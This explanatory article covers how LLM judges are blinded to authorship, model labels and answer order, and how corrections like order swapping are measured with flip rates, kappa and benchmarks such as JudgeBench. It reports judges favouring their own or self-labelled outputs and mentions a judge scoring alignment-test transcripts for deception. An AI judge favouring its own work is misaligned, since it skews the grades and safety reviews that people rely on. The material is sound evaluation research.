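# Blinding graders to model identity, authorship and answer order

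## What graders are not told, and how to tell whether hiding it helps

Blinding a grader means hiding who or what produced the work being graded. In research on AI systems, the work is usually an answer to a question, and the grader is either a person or another language model. Grades can shift with facts that have no bearing on whether an answer is right, so researchers blind graders and take related steps, such as showing the same two answers in both orders.

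In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues showed GPT-4 two answers to the question of how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. The correct answer is 19, the number of integers from −14 to 4. One answer gave only the total, 19. The other split the problem into two cases and found the right range, but miscounted and ended on 20. Although the instructions told GPT-4 to solve the problem itself before comparing, it reproduced the longer answer's working, including the miscount, and chose 20. When asked the same question without seeing either answer, it got 19.

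In that case the text of a wrong answer misled the judge, but other facts can change a grade while the text stays the same. One is the author's name, or even a hint of it. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* that ten current models scored identical material about 0.3 to 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was labelled "your own selection" than when it was labelled "another language model". Another is position. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare two lists of business etiquette tips for Japan, it preferred whichever list came first, and its stated reason each time was that this list was more detailed. The third is whether the judge wrote the answer itself. GPT-4's own answers won about 10% more often when GPT-4 was the judge than when humans were, although the researchers thought their data too limited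 to call that a bias.

### Two ways to grade, and where the grades go

In a pairwise comparison, the grader sees one question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer scoring, the grader sees one answer and gives it a number, from 1 to 10 in Zheng and colleagues' prompt. Position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears, is mainly a problem for pairwise comparison. Labels can distort either kind of grade, and so can the grader having written the answer itself.

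Each method has its own costs. Comparing every pair among n systems takes n(n − 1)/2 match-ups per question, so 10 systems need 45 and 20 systems need 190. Single scores avoid that growth, but they can miss small differences between two answers, and they are likely to drift when someone swaps in a different judge model. To turn many pairwise verdicts into one ranking, researchers commonly fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system i a strength θᵢ such that

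P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(θⱼ − θᵢ)).

Two systems of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning, and a system that is one point stronger has a 73% chance. The formula treats a win due to position the same as a win on merit. If one system's answers always came first, a judge's bias towards the first answer would inflate that system's estimated strength.

Language models took over much of this work because people are slow and expensive; Zheng and colleagues paid their graders, mostly graduate students, around $35 an hour. A language model that grades is called a judge. Some judges' grades go into public rankings. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index in which the most heavily weighted test of office work combines pass-or-fail checks with pairwise comparisons. The firm draws its judges from panels of three models to reduce bias towards a judge's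 own model family. Other grades are used in training. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains models to predict what an AI agent will observe next, using a reward that gives a judge's score nine times the weight of a rule-based correctness check. Any bias in the judge's scores would therefore carry over into the reward, and the rule-based check would have only a tenth of the total weight to offset it.

Judges also help people oversee other models. Anthropic has run Petri, its open-source set of alignment tests, on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. One model simulates scenarios that might draw out deception or cooperation with harmful requests, and a judge scores the transcripts for misaligned behaviour. A scoring error could affect what people believe about a model's safety, which seems worse than a wrong leaderboard rank.

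### Labels, cues and positions

The simplest way to hide authorship is to delete the line that names the author and show the answer under a neutral heading. Even neutral headings may affect verdicts. Claude-v1, a model used as a judge in 2023, gave the same verdict in both orders on only 23.8% of pairs when the answers were labeled Assistant A and Assistant B. That rose to 56.2% when the assistants were renamed, and Zheng and colleagues concluded that the model favored the name "Assistant A" in addition to having a position bias.

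Cues in the text are harder to remove than a label. An answer's vocabulary, layout or habits of reasoning may still reveal its author, so some researchers reword answers before grading. It is unclear how much rewording can hide, because a model's choice of content can also identify it. Chae and colleagues removed writing style entirely by having each of ten models choose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 pre-written sentences. A simple classifier still identified the right model 50.7% of the time, against 10% by guessing. However, the classifier had labelled examples to compare against, and a judge without them may not detect the same pattern.

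Answer order can't be hidden from a grader, because one answer has to come first, so the evaluator can only arrange for its effect to cancel. In an order swap, the grader judges each pair twice, with the answers exchanged the second time. Under the cautious rule that Zheng and colleagues adopted, an answer wins only if it wins both times; otherwise the pair counts as a tie. The alternative is to assign positions at random and grade each pair once, which takes half as many gradings. Over many pairs, the bias then favours neither system, so random assignment can make a ranking fair. But each verdict keeps whatever bias it had, including verdicts that decide which of two answers a model learns from.

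The 2023 evidence suggests that asking graders to ignore a fact, instead of hiding it from them, is a weak remedy. Zheng and colleagues' standard prompt included instructions to avoid position bias and not to favour certain names. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both answer orders on 65.0% of pairs with this prompt, and on 62.5% with a shorter version that omitted those warnings and the request for an explanation. The test was hard because both answers in each pair came from the same model and were often nearly indistinguishable.

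### Consistency, human preference and ground truth

Whether hiding something has helped depends on what one measures afterwards, and studies in this field use three yardsticks that are easy to confuse.

Consistency is a grader's agreement with itself. To measure it, an evaluator can repeat the same request, swap the two answers, or reword the instruction, and count how often the verdict stays the same. When the answers are swapped, the usual measure is the flip rate, the share of pairs for which the preferred answer changes. Consistency is easy to measure because the evaluator doesn't need to know which answer is right, but for the same reason it doesn't measure correctness. In *JudgeSense*, a benchmark of how judges respond to reworded instructions, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) point out that a judge that gets every item wrong in the same way under both wordings receives a perfect score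 on their measure. They intend this and treat correctness separately.

Agreement with human preference measures how often the judge chooses what people choose. The figure depends heavily on how ties are handled. On the opening questions of MT-Bench, an 80-question set that Zheng and colleagues wrote, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of the pairs where both sides expressed a clear preference, while two humans agreed with each other on 81%. With ties included, and order-dependent verdicts counted as ties, the figures were 66% and 63%. Human preferences can also change. In the same study, people shown a GPT-4 judgment that contradicted their own called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

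Ground truth is a verdict fixed independently of the grader, such as a known solution or a passed test. The inequality has one. For tasks without one, such as writing a travel blog post, human preference is often the best standard available.

A judge can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had two small open models score each answer three times. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of items and Qwen2.5-7B on 92.3%, yet LLaMA matched human ratings less closely. On mathematics, its correlation with the human scores was 0.026, against 0.506 for Qwen. Human preference can also differ from correctness. In the human votes on MT-Bench answers, Bellibatlu and colleagues found that people had picked the longer answer in roughly 70% of usable comparisons. The longer answers may really have been better that often,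 but the votes alone are not enough to tell. A judge that had only learned to favour length would also agree with the votes fairly well.

### Cohen's kappa, and the judge that always picks the first answer

Raw agreement has a further defect, which is that two graders will agree fairly often by luck. Cohen's kappa, written κ, subtracts the luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ the share that chance would produce, given how often each grader uses each verdict. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Suppose a judge grades 100 pairs with known solutions, and the correct answer comes first in exactly half of them:

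| | Judge picks first | Judge picks second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer is correct | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Second answer is correct | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The judge is right on 40 + 30 = 70 pairs, so pₒ = 0.70. By chance, the judge's answers and the solutions would both be "first" with probability 0.6 × 0.5 and both be "second" with probability 0.4 × 0.5, so pₑ = 0.50. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40, well below the raw agreement of 0.70.

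The correction matters most when one verdict is much more common than the other. Two graders who each give the same verdict 95% of the time will agree 90.5% of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) use this case in *Rating Roulette* to argue against uncorrected figures.

A judge that always picked the first answer would return the same 100 verdicts on every run of the pairs in the table, so it would be perfectly repeatable. It would be right on 50 pairs, but chance agreement would also be 0.50, so kappa would be 0. Only swapping the answers would expose it, because its preferred answer would then change on every pair. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found a milder version of this pattern, with near-perfect repeatability alongside marked position bias, in two of the 21 judges it audited.

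A badly built test can completely hide a judge's position bias. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark partly because it put the correct answer first in every pairwise item, so a judge that always answered "A" looked the same as a flawless one. Kappa would not have helped, because when every correct answer and every verdict is "A", observed and chance agreement are both 1 and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

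### Two questions about every correction

Under the cautious order swap, the judge that always picks first gives conflicting verdicts on all 100 pairs, so all 100 become ties. This removes the position bias completely, but the judge is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If a tie counts as half a point, its score stays at 50%. If a tie counts as an error when one answer is correct, its score falls from 50% to zero.

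Real corrections are less extreme, but they can also remove a bias while leaving accuracy unchanged or even reducing it. Each correction therefore needs two tests, one of whether the bias shrinks and one of whether the grades become more accurate.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared nine debiasing strategies on five judges. A prompt that combined a scoring rubric with step-by-step reasoning, run with the answers in both orders, raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human votes by 11.5 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o showed no statistically significant gain, though with 400 pairs the study could easily have missed an improvement of less than four or five points. Because the study measured agreement with human preferences, even the large gains do not show that the judges became more correct.

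Correcting for bias may hardly matter when ranking whole systems. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, ranked models by a judge's pairwise preferences and compared the result with a ranking by accuracy. The two rankings had a rank correlation above 0.9 on four of five benchmarks. Adjusting for answer style and for the judge's preference for its own model family had only a minor effect on the rankings. These results are less reassuring for someone who needs the verdict on a particular pair, because errors that average out over thousands of comparisons can still make that verdict wrong.

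A correction that reduces one bias can worsen others. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a separate critic model, trained to spot biased verdicts, whose feedback the judge reads before deciding again. With the critic, all three judges became more accurate on items where the wrong answer was padded and long, but less accurate on items where the wrong answer had the more professional formatting. Gemma 4 26B, for instance, fell from 91.2% to 88.6% on the formatting items. All three judges' verdicts also came to depend more on answer order, even though the critic's training had covered position bias. Gemma's order consistency fell from 83.7% to 60.4%. The researchers measured only consistency for position, so their figures don't show how the critic affected the number of correct verdicts there.

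## Swapping two answers: GPT-4 and ChatGPT as judges of 80 questions

*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 experiment that measured position bias and agreement with people. The experiment used the 80 questions of the Vicuna benchmark, which fall into nine categories such as writing, coding and common sense. Each question had one answer from ChatGPT and one from Vicuna-13B, an open model built on Meta's LLaMA. GPT-4 and ChatGPT judged the answers, so ChatGPT was comparing its own answers with a competitor's.

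The researchers' prompt contained the question and both answers, under the headings Assistant 1 and Assistant 2. They asked the judge to score each answer from 1 to 10 and then give an explanation, and told it not to let the order of the answers affect its judgment. Each judge graded every pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time. The researchers then repeated the test with answers from Alpaca-13B, another open model, in place of ChatGPT's.

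| Judge | Vicuna's opponent | Vicuna's wins when shown first | Vicuna's wins when shown second | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 37 of 80 (46.3%) |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 66 of 80 (82.5%) |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 4 of 80 (5.0%) |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 42 of 80 (52.5%) |

When Vicuna was compared with ChatGPT, swapping the answers changed 46.3% of GPT-4's verdicts and 82.5% of ChatGPT's, despite the instruction to ignore order. These figures are slightly broader than a flip rate because they also include wins that became ties. GPT-4 tended to favour the first answer and ChatGPT the second. With ChatGPT as judge, Vicuna won 2 of the 80 questions in one order and 66 in the other.

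GPT-4's verdicts were far more stable when the opponent was Alpaca. Wang and colleagues suspected that this was because the answers differed more in quality, so they grouped the pairs by the gap between the two answers' scores. GPT-4 often changed its verdict after the answers were swapped when the gap was one point or less, but its verdicts were fairly stable when the gap was three points or more.

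*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) found the same pattern using gaps between human ratings. Judges compared school texts that teachers had already rated for how easy they were to understand. GPT-5.4-mini chose the same text in both orders on 66% of the pairs with the closest ratings and on 96% of the pairs with ratings furthest apart.

### A content margin and an order offset

A simple model explains why conflicts gather on close pairs. Let m be the content margin, meaning the number of points by which the judge would score answer X above answer Y if position had no effect. Let b be the order offset, the number of points that the first position adds to an answer's lead. If the judge favours the second position, b is negative. X's lead over Y is then

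X shown first: m + b

X shown second: m − b

The average of X's leads in the two orders is m, and half the difference between them is b. The two verdicts conflict when |m| is smaller than |b|. If m is 1 and b is 1.5, X leads by 2.5 points when it comes first and trails by 0.5 when it comes second. If m is 3 and b is still 1.5, X leads by 4.5 and 1.5 points, so it wins both times. Wang and colleagues illustrate the bias with a case where GPT-4 scored one answer 9 to 7 in one order and 7 to 9 in the other. Here m is 0 and b is 2, so the answers tie on average.

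Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, estimated both quantities for three recent judges, using a five-step verdict scale from −2 to +2. Two judges favoured the second position, each with b at −0.33, while Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano favoured the first, with b at +0.89. They checked this by having each judge compare an answer with itself, so that m had to be zero. Nemotron's average verdict was +0.92, close to its estimated b.

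The other two judges declared a tie on more than 95% of these identical pairs, even though they had a measurable offset on different answers. The five-step scale may have rounded a small offset down to a tie, or the offset may vanish when there is nothing to compare. Either way, a test on identical answers can miss a bias that affects ordinary pairs. The judges in Zheng and colleagues' 2023 study always called identical answers a tie, yet one of them, Claude-v1, favoured the first answer on 75.0% of pairs that were merely similar. Offsets still differ widely among current judges. *BayesJudge* (2026) found an offset near zero for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a strong lean towards the second answer for Claude Haiku 4.5, so an evaluator can't assume a value for b.

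Averaging recovers m exactly only if coming first adds the same number of points to either answer. The ends of the scoring scale can break that assumption. Suppose X deserves 10 out of 10, Y deserves 8, and coming first adds 2 points. X can't score above 10, so it leads 10 to 8 when it comes first and ties 10 to 10 when it comes second. X still wins on average, but by 1 point instead of the true margin of 2.

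A more serious limitation is that m, the content margin, includes everything that moves with the answer. A judge that favors long answers or its own writing will do so in either order, so averaging over both orders would not remove that preference. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by adding a reworded copy of each answer's own list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%.

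### Combining the two gradings

Wang and colleagues averaged each answer's scores over both orders and picked the answer with the higher average as the winner. But many judges only name a winner, so an evaluator needs a rule for pairs where the two orders produce different verdicts. The evaluator can call the pair a tie, as Zheng and colleagues did on MT-Bench, leave it out, or count it as an error. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) uses the last rule in its "consistent accuracy", the share of pairs on which the judge identifies the better answer in both orders. Grading each pair only once, in random order, avoids conflicts.

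Suppose a judge grades 100 pairs, each with one better answer, and never declares a tie. It picks the better answer in both orders on 70 pairs and the worse answer in both orders on 10. On the remaining 20, its choice flips when the order changes.

| Rule | Credit for the 20 flipped pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Grade once, in random order | 10 on average | 80% expected |
| Call conflicts ties, worth half a point | 10 | 80% |
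| Count conflicts as wrong | 0 | 70% |
| Drop conflicts | none, and only 80 pairs remain | 87.5% |
| Average the scores | 0 to 20, depending on the margins | 70% to 90% |

When swapping the answers flips the verdict, exactly one of the two verdicts is right. Grading such a pair once in random order therefore has an even chance of being right, and counting it as a tie worth half credit gives the same expected score without the random variation. If the evaluator keeps only the verdicts, grading in both orders can't raise expected accuracy above that of grading once in random order. It also doesn't correct the 10 errors that the judge makes in both orders.

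Swapping does make the estimate less noisy. If the 100 pairs are a random sample from a large pool, the standard error of the accuracy figure is 4.0 percentage points with one random order and 3.3 with both orders. But grading 200 pairs once each takes the same number of judge calls as grading 100 pairs in both orders, and it lowers the standard error to 2.8 points. For a judge with 80% accuracy, swapping is the better use of those calls only if the judge changes its verdict on more than 32% of pairs. This calculation leaves out the work of getting new questions and answers, which may be substantial.

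Skipping both the swap and the randomisation is much riskier. In one format, Gondara and colleagues had judges compare each pair of a question's candidate answers once, always showing the earlier-listed answer first. On questions with four candidates, Nemotron's top choice was the first-listed answer 67.5% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if position had no effect.

The rule for handling conflicts matters a great deal when comparing judges. A second judge might be right in both orders on 60 pairs, wrong in both on none, and flip on the other 40. It would also score 80% with a random order. Its score would fall to 60% if conflicts counted as wrong and rise to 100% if the evaluator dropped them, so dropping conflicts can reward a judge for inconsistent verdicts.

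Zheng and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared three judges with real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between answers from two anonymous models. With conflicts treated as ties, GPT-4 agreed with the visitors on 64% of votes and Claude-v1 on 53%. Leaving out all ties and conflicts raised the figures to 87% and 84%. This removed most of Claude's disadvantage, but it also left only 1,475 of 3,062 votes in Claude's comparison, against 1,944 of 3,066 in GPT-4's. An agreement figure that leaves out conflicts is hard to interpret without the number of votes that remain.

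Calling a conflict a tie can also raise or lower a judge's agreement with the reference verdicts, depending on whether those verdicts include ties. Soumik gave a tie no credit when people had named a winner. On MT-Bench, where people sometimes declare ties, swapping raised the five judges' agreement with people by 0.7 to 4.7 points. On a benchmark where one answer is clearly better, swapping lowered GPT-4o's agreement from 73.4% to 62.3%.

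### Keeping the strength of each preference

Averaging scores can do better than a random order because it uses the size of each margin. In the 100-pair example, it leaves the 80 consistent verdicts unchanged and decides the 20 flipped pairs by the sign of the average margin. If it decides 14 of them correctly, accuracy rises from 80% to 84%. If it decides only 10 correctly, it does no better than a random order. Flipped pairs are the ones with small margins, so the judge's content preference may be least reliable on the pairs that averaging has to decide.

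Some of that preference is useful. A language model assigns a probability to each possible verdict before it outputs one, and an evaluator with access to those probabilities can average them over both answer orders. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared this with combining the two final verdicts. Their judge, Llama-3.1-8B, could pick either answer or a tie, and a tie earned half a point. On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs with a labelled better answer, accuracy was 56.7% when they combined the final verdicts and 73.1% when they combined the probabilities before choosing a verdict. The two methods agree whenever the two verdicts do, so the whole gain came from pairs on which the verdicts conflicted.

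The benefit is much smaller for a stronger judge, which rarely contradicts itself and so leaves few conflicts for averaging to settle. When GPT-4o had to choose between two answers without the option of a tie, combining the probabilities from both orders before picking a winner raised its accuracy from 88.4% to 88.6% if it explained its reasoning, and from 89.7% to 90.5% if it did not.

An evaluator ranking many items may not need to settle each conflict. In Brocai and Becker's study, the small model Gemma-3-4B chose the same text in both orders on only 22% of pairs. When its choice changed with the order, it nearly always favoured the first text. The ranking built from its verdicts in both orders still had a correlation of 0.68 with the teachers' ranking, about the same as the 0.69 for GPT-5.4-nano, which was consistent on 78% of pairs. Showing each pair in both orders stopped the bias from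 favouring any particular text, and the consistent verdicts on widely separated pairs were enough to recover much of the ranking.

But balancing order can also make a real difference between two systems look smaller. Against Alpaca, Vicuna's average win rate over both positions was 92.5% with GPT-4 as judge and 63.8% with ChatGPT. When a judge strongly favors one position, many modest advantages turn into one win for each side, which pulls the win rate towards 50%.

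### How much of the 2023 improvement came from swapping

Wang and colleagues reported that their corrections raised agreement with human verdicts by 9.8 percentage points for GPT-4 and about 14 for ChatGPT. The full method combined three changes: asking the judge to write its reasons before its scores, averaging several samples from the judge, and showing the answers in both orders. Their results include the intermediate steps, so the contributions can be separated.

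| Method | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Scores first, then explanation | 52.7% | 44.4% |
| Reasons first, one sample | 56.5% | 52.6% |
| Reasons first, six samples | 60.9% | 55.6% |
| Reasons first, three samples in each order | 62.5% | 58.8% |

The last two rows are the fair test of swapping because both use six samples. Balanced order added 1.6 points for GPT-4 and 3.2 for ChatGPT, roughly a sixth and a fifth of the total gains. Asking for reasons first added 3.8 and 8.2 points, and taking six samples instead of one added 4.4 and 3.0. The unbalanced rows are averages over 100 runs with the answers in random order, so the test compares balanced order with random order, and the theory gives little reason to expect a large difference between them.

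With 80 questions, 1.6 points is about one question and 3.2 points is between two and three. The standard error of a 62.5% score on 80 questions is about 5.4 points. A comparison on the same questions would be more precise than that standard error suggests, but the researchers gave no confidence intervals. We should probably read the gain from swapping as a plausible small improvement whose size is largely unknown.

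The human verdicts are also a limited standard. Three authors independently marked each comparison as a win, tie or loss, with the answers in random order, and the majority opinion became the reference. On average, each author agreed with the majority on only 71.7% of questions, even though their own vote counted towards it. These figures therefore measure agreement with a small panel whose members often disagreed, rather than accuracy against ground truth.

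Asking for reasons first may have helped because a language model writes its output from left to right, so an explanation written after the scores can't influence them. For ChatGPT, putting reasons first and averaging three samples cut the conflict rate from 82.5% to 35.0%, without balancing the order of the answers. ChatGPT's conflict rate also fell to 50.0% when the prompt asked which answer was better instead of asking for two scores, even without reasons first.

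It is unclear how far this lesson extends to other judges. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that asking for reasoning first made severe position bias more common in their tests. In *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) found that the order made almost no difference to the consistency of a judge they had trained, which was 73.5% when it gave scores first and 74.4% when it explained first. With scores first, its conflicting verdicts favoured the first answer on 19.8% of pairs and the second on 6.7%. With explanations first, the split was 15.1% to 10.6%, so its average lean towards the first answer was smaller.

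### Using conflicts to decide what people should check

Even when swapping does little for accuracy, it can show which verdicts deserve a second look. Wang and colleagues sampled three verdicts in each order and measured how mixed the six verdicts were, using the entropy

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of the six verdicts that were wins, ties or losses, and the sum runs over those three outcomes. Six identical verdicts give an entropy of 0. Three wins and three losses give about 0.69 with natural logarithms. The researchers sent the 20% of questions with the highest entropy to human annotators and kept the judge's verdict on the rest. Agreement with the reference rose from 62.5% to 73.8% for GPT-4 and from 58.8% to 71.3% for ChatGPT.

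Part of this gain was automatic, because the annotators' majority opinion replaced the judge's verdict on 16 questions and was also the reference. If the same annotations were used for both, all 16 were correct by construction. In that case, the totals imply that GPT-4's own verdicts matched the reference on 7 of those 16 questions and on 43 of the other 64. So the judge did seem less reliable on questions with mixed verdicts, though 16 questions is a very small sample.

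With ChatGPT as judge, choosing questions for human review by entropy across both orders also worked better than using entropy from six samples in a single order, and both methods beat random choice. Gradings in a fixed order can all share the same position bias, so six verdicts may match only because of that bias. The combined procedure with ChatGPT cost an estimated $18.30 for the 80 questions, compared with $30 for one person to annotate them all.

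### Swapping during training

Zhu and colleagues objected to counting conflicting verdicts as ties. They called the rule a "compromise" that doubles the cost of evaluation without making the judge more reliable. They seem right about reliability, since the judge will produce just as many conflicting verdicts however the evaluator scores them.

Their alternative was swap augmentation. They were training open models to reproduce GPT-4's judgments, using examples that contained a question, two answers, and GPT-4's scores and reasons. They could make a second version of each example by swapping the answers, their scores, and the references to them in GPT-4's explanation. The same answer then wins from both positions in the training data, so position no longer helps predict the verdict.

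In a test with a 7-billion-parameter judge and 3,500 original training examples, swap augmentation raised consistency from 73.5% to 78.9%, but raised agreement with GPT-4 only from 75.9% to 76.5%. Increasing the examples to 100,000 without augmentation raised agreement much more, to 83.7%, and raised consistency to 82.6%.

A later experiment found a similar split between consistency and agreement. *DashArena* (2026), a benchmark for data dashboards built by language models, includes a judge trained on 255 pairs and their swapped copies. When its developers removed the copies but kept the total number of training exposures equal, agreement with people fell by 1.0 point, while consistency fell from 93.9% to 83.8%. Because the exposures were equal, extra training can't explain the difference. The interval for the loss of consistency was wide, from 1.0 to 19.2 points.

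One reason for the small gains in agreement may be that swap augmentation copies the teacher's mistakes. If GPT-4 chose a worse answer because it came first, the augmented data labels that answer as better in both positions. The student no longer learns to favour the first answer, which is an improvement, but it still learns from a wrong label. Grading each training pair in both orders before creating the examples would catch some of these errors, but Zhu and colleagues wanted to avoid grading every pair twice.

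Another drawback, according to *J4R* (2025), is that the model learns from the two versions as if they were unrelated examples, so nothing in the training directly penalises it for contradicting itself. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and receives rewards for good ones, can link the two versions. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) placed both orders of each pair in the same training batch and added a reward that the judge earned only by choosing the better answer in both orders. A judge that always picked the first answer, or consistently picked the worse answer, would never earn this reward.

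This reward depends on knowing which answer is better. For mathematics problems, Whitehouse and colleagues paired a correct answer with a model's answer that did not reach the known solution. For open-ended requests, they had a model respond to a distorted version of the request and treated that response as the worse one. That label is less certain, because a response to a slightly altered request could occasionally be the better answer to the original.

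## Swapping two answers when one is known to be correct

Like Bellibatlu and colleagues, Kirin built a test that always showed the better answer first. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects this mistake, which appeared in an earlier version of the paper. The earlier version tested an evaluator, a small network that read a language model's internal states and predicted which of two replies a person had preferred. Kirin showed the replies in random order during training but always put the preferred reply first in the test, where the evaluator scored 95.2%.

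Kirin later reran the test on all 8,552 test pairs. The evaluator scored 94.9% when the preferred reply came first and 19.2% when it came second. On 75.8% of pairs, it chose the first reply in both orders. These scores measure agreement with human preference rather than ground truth, but a fixed order distorts either kind of accuracy in the same way.

These figures imply that the evaluator chose the preferred reply in both orders on about 19% of pairs and the other reply in both orders on about 5%. From those shares one can work out what other scoring rules would have reported for the same evaluator:

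| Scoring rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Preferred reply always first | 94.9% |
| Preferred reply always second | 19.2% |
| One random order per pair | 57.1% |
| Both orders, conflicts count as wrong | about 19% |
| Both orders, conflicts dropped | about 79% |
| Both orders, scores averaged | 64.7% |

The fixed order also made the training results misleading. On the fixed-order test, accuracy rose from 83.0% after the first pass through the training data to 94.9% after the second, then fell to 63.0% by the fifth. Kirin had originally credited the peak to a well-timed learning-rate schedule. When scores were averaged over both orders, accuracy rose slowly from 63.7% to 65.3%, with no peak. The evaluator's order offset had grown and then vanished, so choosing the version with the highest fixed-order score meant choosing the one with the most position bias.

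Kirin had checked for order effects the first time, but with a method that could not detect a constant offset. The check measured the correlation between the scores in the two orders on 100 swapped pairs. The result was −0.94, which looked good, but adding the same number to every score would not have changed it.

RewardBench, a common test for judges, can produce the same error. According to Norman and colleagues, its standard loading code puts the better answer first in every pair, although the benchmark's official script for language-model judges randomises the order. The fixed order also makes Cohen's kappa useless, because observed and chance agreement are then equal however good the judge is, so Norman and colleagues had predicted kappas of at most 0.05. With the order randomised, their 21 judges had kappas between 0.616 and 0.898.

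### Counting contradictions as errors

Random order makes a test fair on average. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) adopted a stricter rule for its 350 pairs of answers, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. The pairs answer difficult questions whose answers a program can check, on general knowledge (154), reasoning (98), mathematics (56) and coding (42). GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the researchers kept the questions that it got right at least once and wrong at least once. Because the same model wrote both answers in a pair, differences in writing style give a judge little help. The researchers also used a second model to remove answers that the checking program had marked wrong only because of their formatting.

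Each judge grades every pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time. It gets credit if it picks the correct answer both times, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. Contradictory verdicts and double ties count as wrong. The "consistent accuracy" in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* is slightly stricter, because a correct choice paired with a tie earns no credit.

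For a judge that never declares a tie, both rules give

score = p − f/2

where p is the judge's accuracy averaged over the two orders and f is its flip rate. Each flipped pair adds one right and one wrong verdict to p, but earns nothing under these rules. A judge that is right 70% of the time and flips on 30% of pairs therefore scores 55%.

This changes what counts as chance performance. A judge that tosses a coin for every verdict scores 25%. To score 50% without skill, a judge would have to guess and then stick with the same answer after the swap. Tan and colleagues said that GPT-4o, which scored 50.9% with their simplest prompt, did no better than random guessing, and that most of the specially trained judges they tested did worse. Both descriptions seem too harsh. PandaLM, one of the trained judges, did score below the coin-tossing level, at 13.1%, which suggests that it often contradicted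 itself or failed to name a winner.

The rule also complicates comparisons with reward models, which score each answer separately and so can't change their choice when the order changes. A reward model that guesses will score 50%. The five that Tan and colleagues tested scored 59.4% to 64.3%, against 56.6% for GPT-4o with a more detailed prompt. The researchers concluded that small reward models can match much more powerful judges, but at least part of the gap could come from a penalty that applies only to judges.

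The best early score on the 2024 benchmark was 80.9%, from OpenAI's o3-mini at high reasoning effort. At low effort it scored 70.6%. Judges have improved a lot since then. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 95.6% of these pairs and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 96.4%. That measure was more lenient, with one grading per pair and ties left out. But both models had flip rates of about 2%, so the stricter rule would probably lower each score by only about a point.

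### Twenty-one judges in spring 2026

Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges in March and April 2026, using MT-Bench with its human votes, JudgeBench with its known answers, and RewardBench. On MT-Bench, they had every pair graded in both orders and measured position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of gradings that the first-shown answer won. The bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. It was 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so two models from the same family and generation can differ widely.

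The sizes of these biases call for some caution, because Qwen's bias of 0.192 is slightly larger than its flip rate on the same benchmark, 0.189. When each pair is judged in both orders and there are no ties, the measured bias can't exceed half the flip rate, since a judge that prefers the same answer in both orders gives each position one win. Ties or a different scale may explain the mismatch.

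Qwen is clearly sensitive to order, since swapping the two answers changed its preference on 18.9% of MT-Bench pairs and 36.7% of JudgeBench pairs. It was the most repeatable judge in the audit, with an agreement of 0.992 (1 means identical verdicts) between repeated runs on MT-Bench. On JudgeBench, its kappa was only 0.289 and its raw accuracy was 64.5%. If ties were rare, the formula above puts its score under JudgeBench's own rule at about 46%.

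A low position bias did not guarantee stable or accurate verdicts. GPT-5.4-mini had a bias of 0.013, but it changed its verdict on 13.7% of MT-Bench pairs when the answers were swapped. These inconsistent verdicts apparently favored the first and second positions about equally often, so they nearly cancelled in the average. GPT-5.4 had a larger bias, 0.083, but was more accurate on JudgeBench, with a kappa of 0.606 compared with 0.372 for GPT-5.4-mini.

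The median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, probably because many judges have small content margins when the solutions are difficult. Llama 3.3 70B flipped on 7.7% of MT-Bench pairs and 25.3% of JudgeBench pairs. Two judges flipped less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 3.8% to 2.2%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 3.5% to 2.0%. They were the two most accurate judges on JudgeBench, which fits this explanation, since a judge that identifies the correct solution has a large margin.

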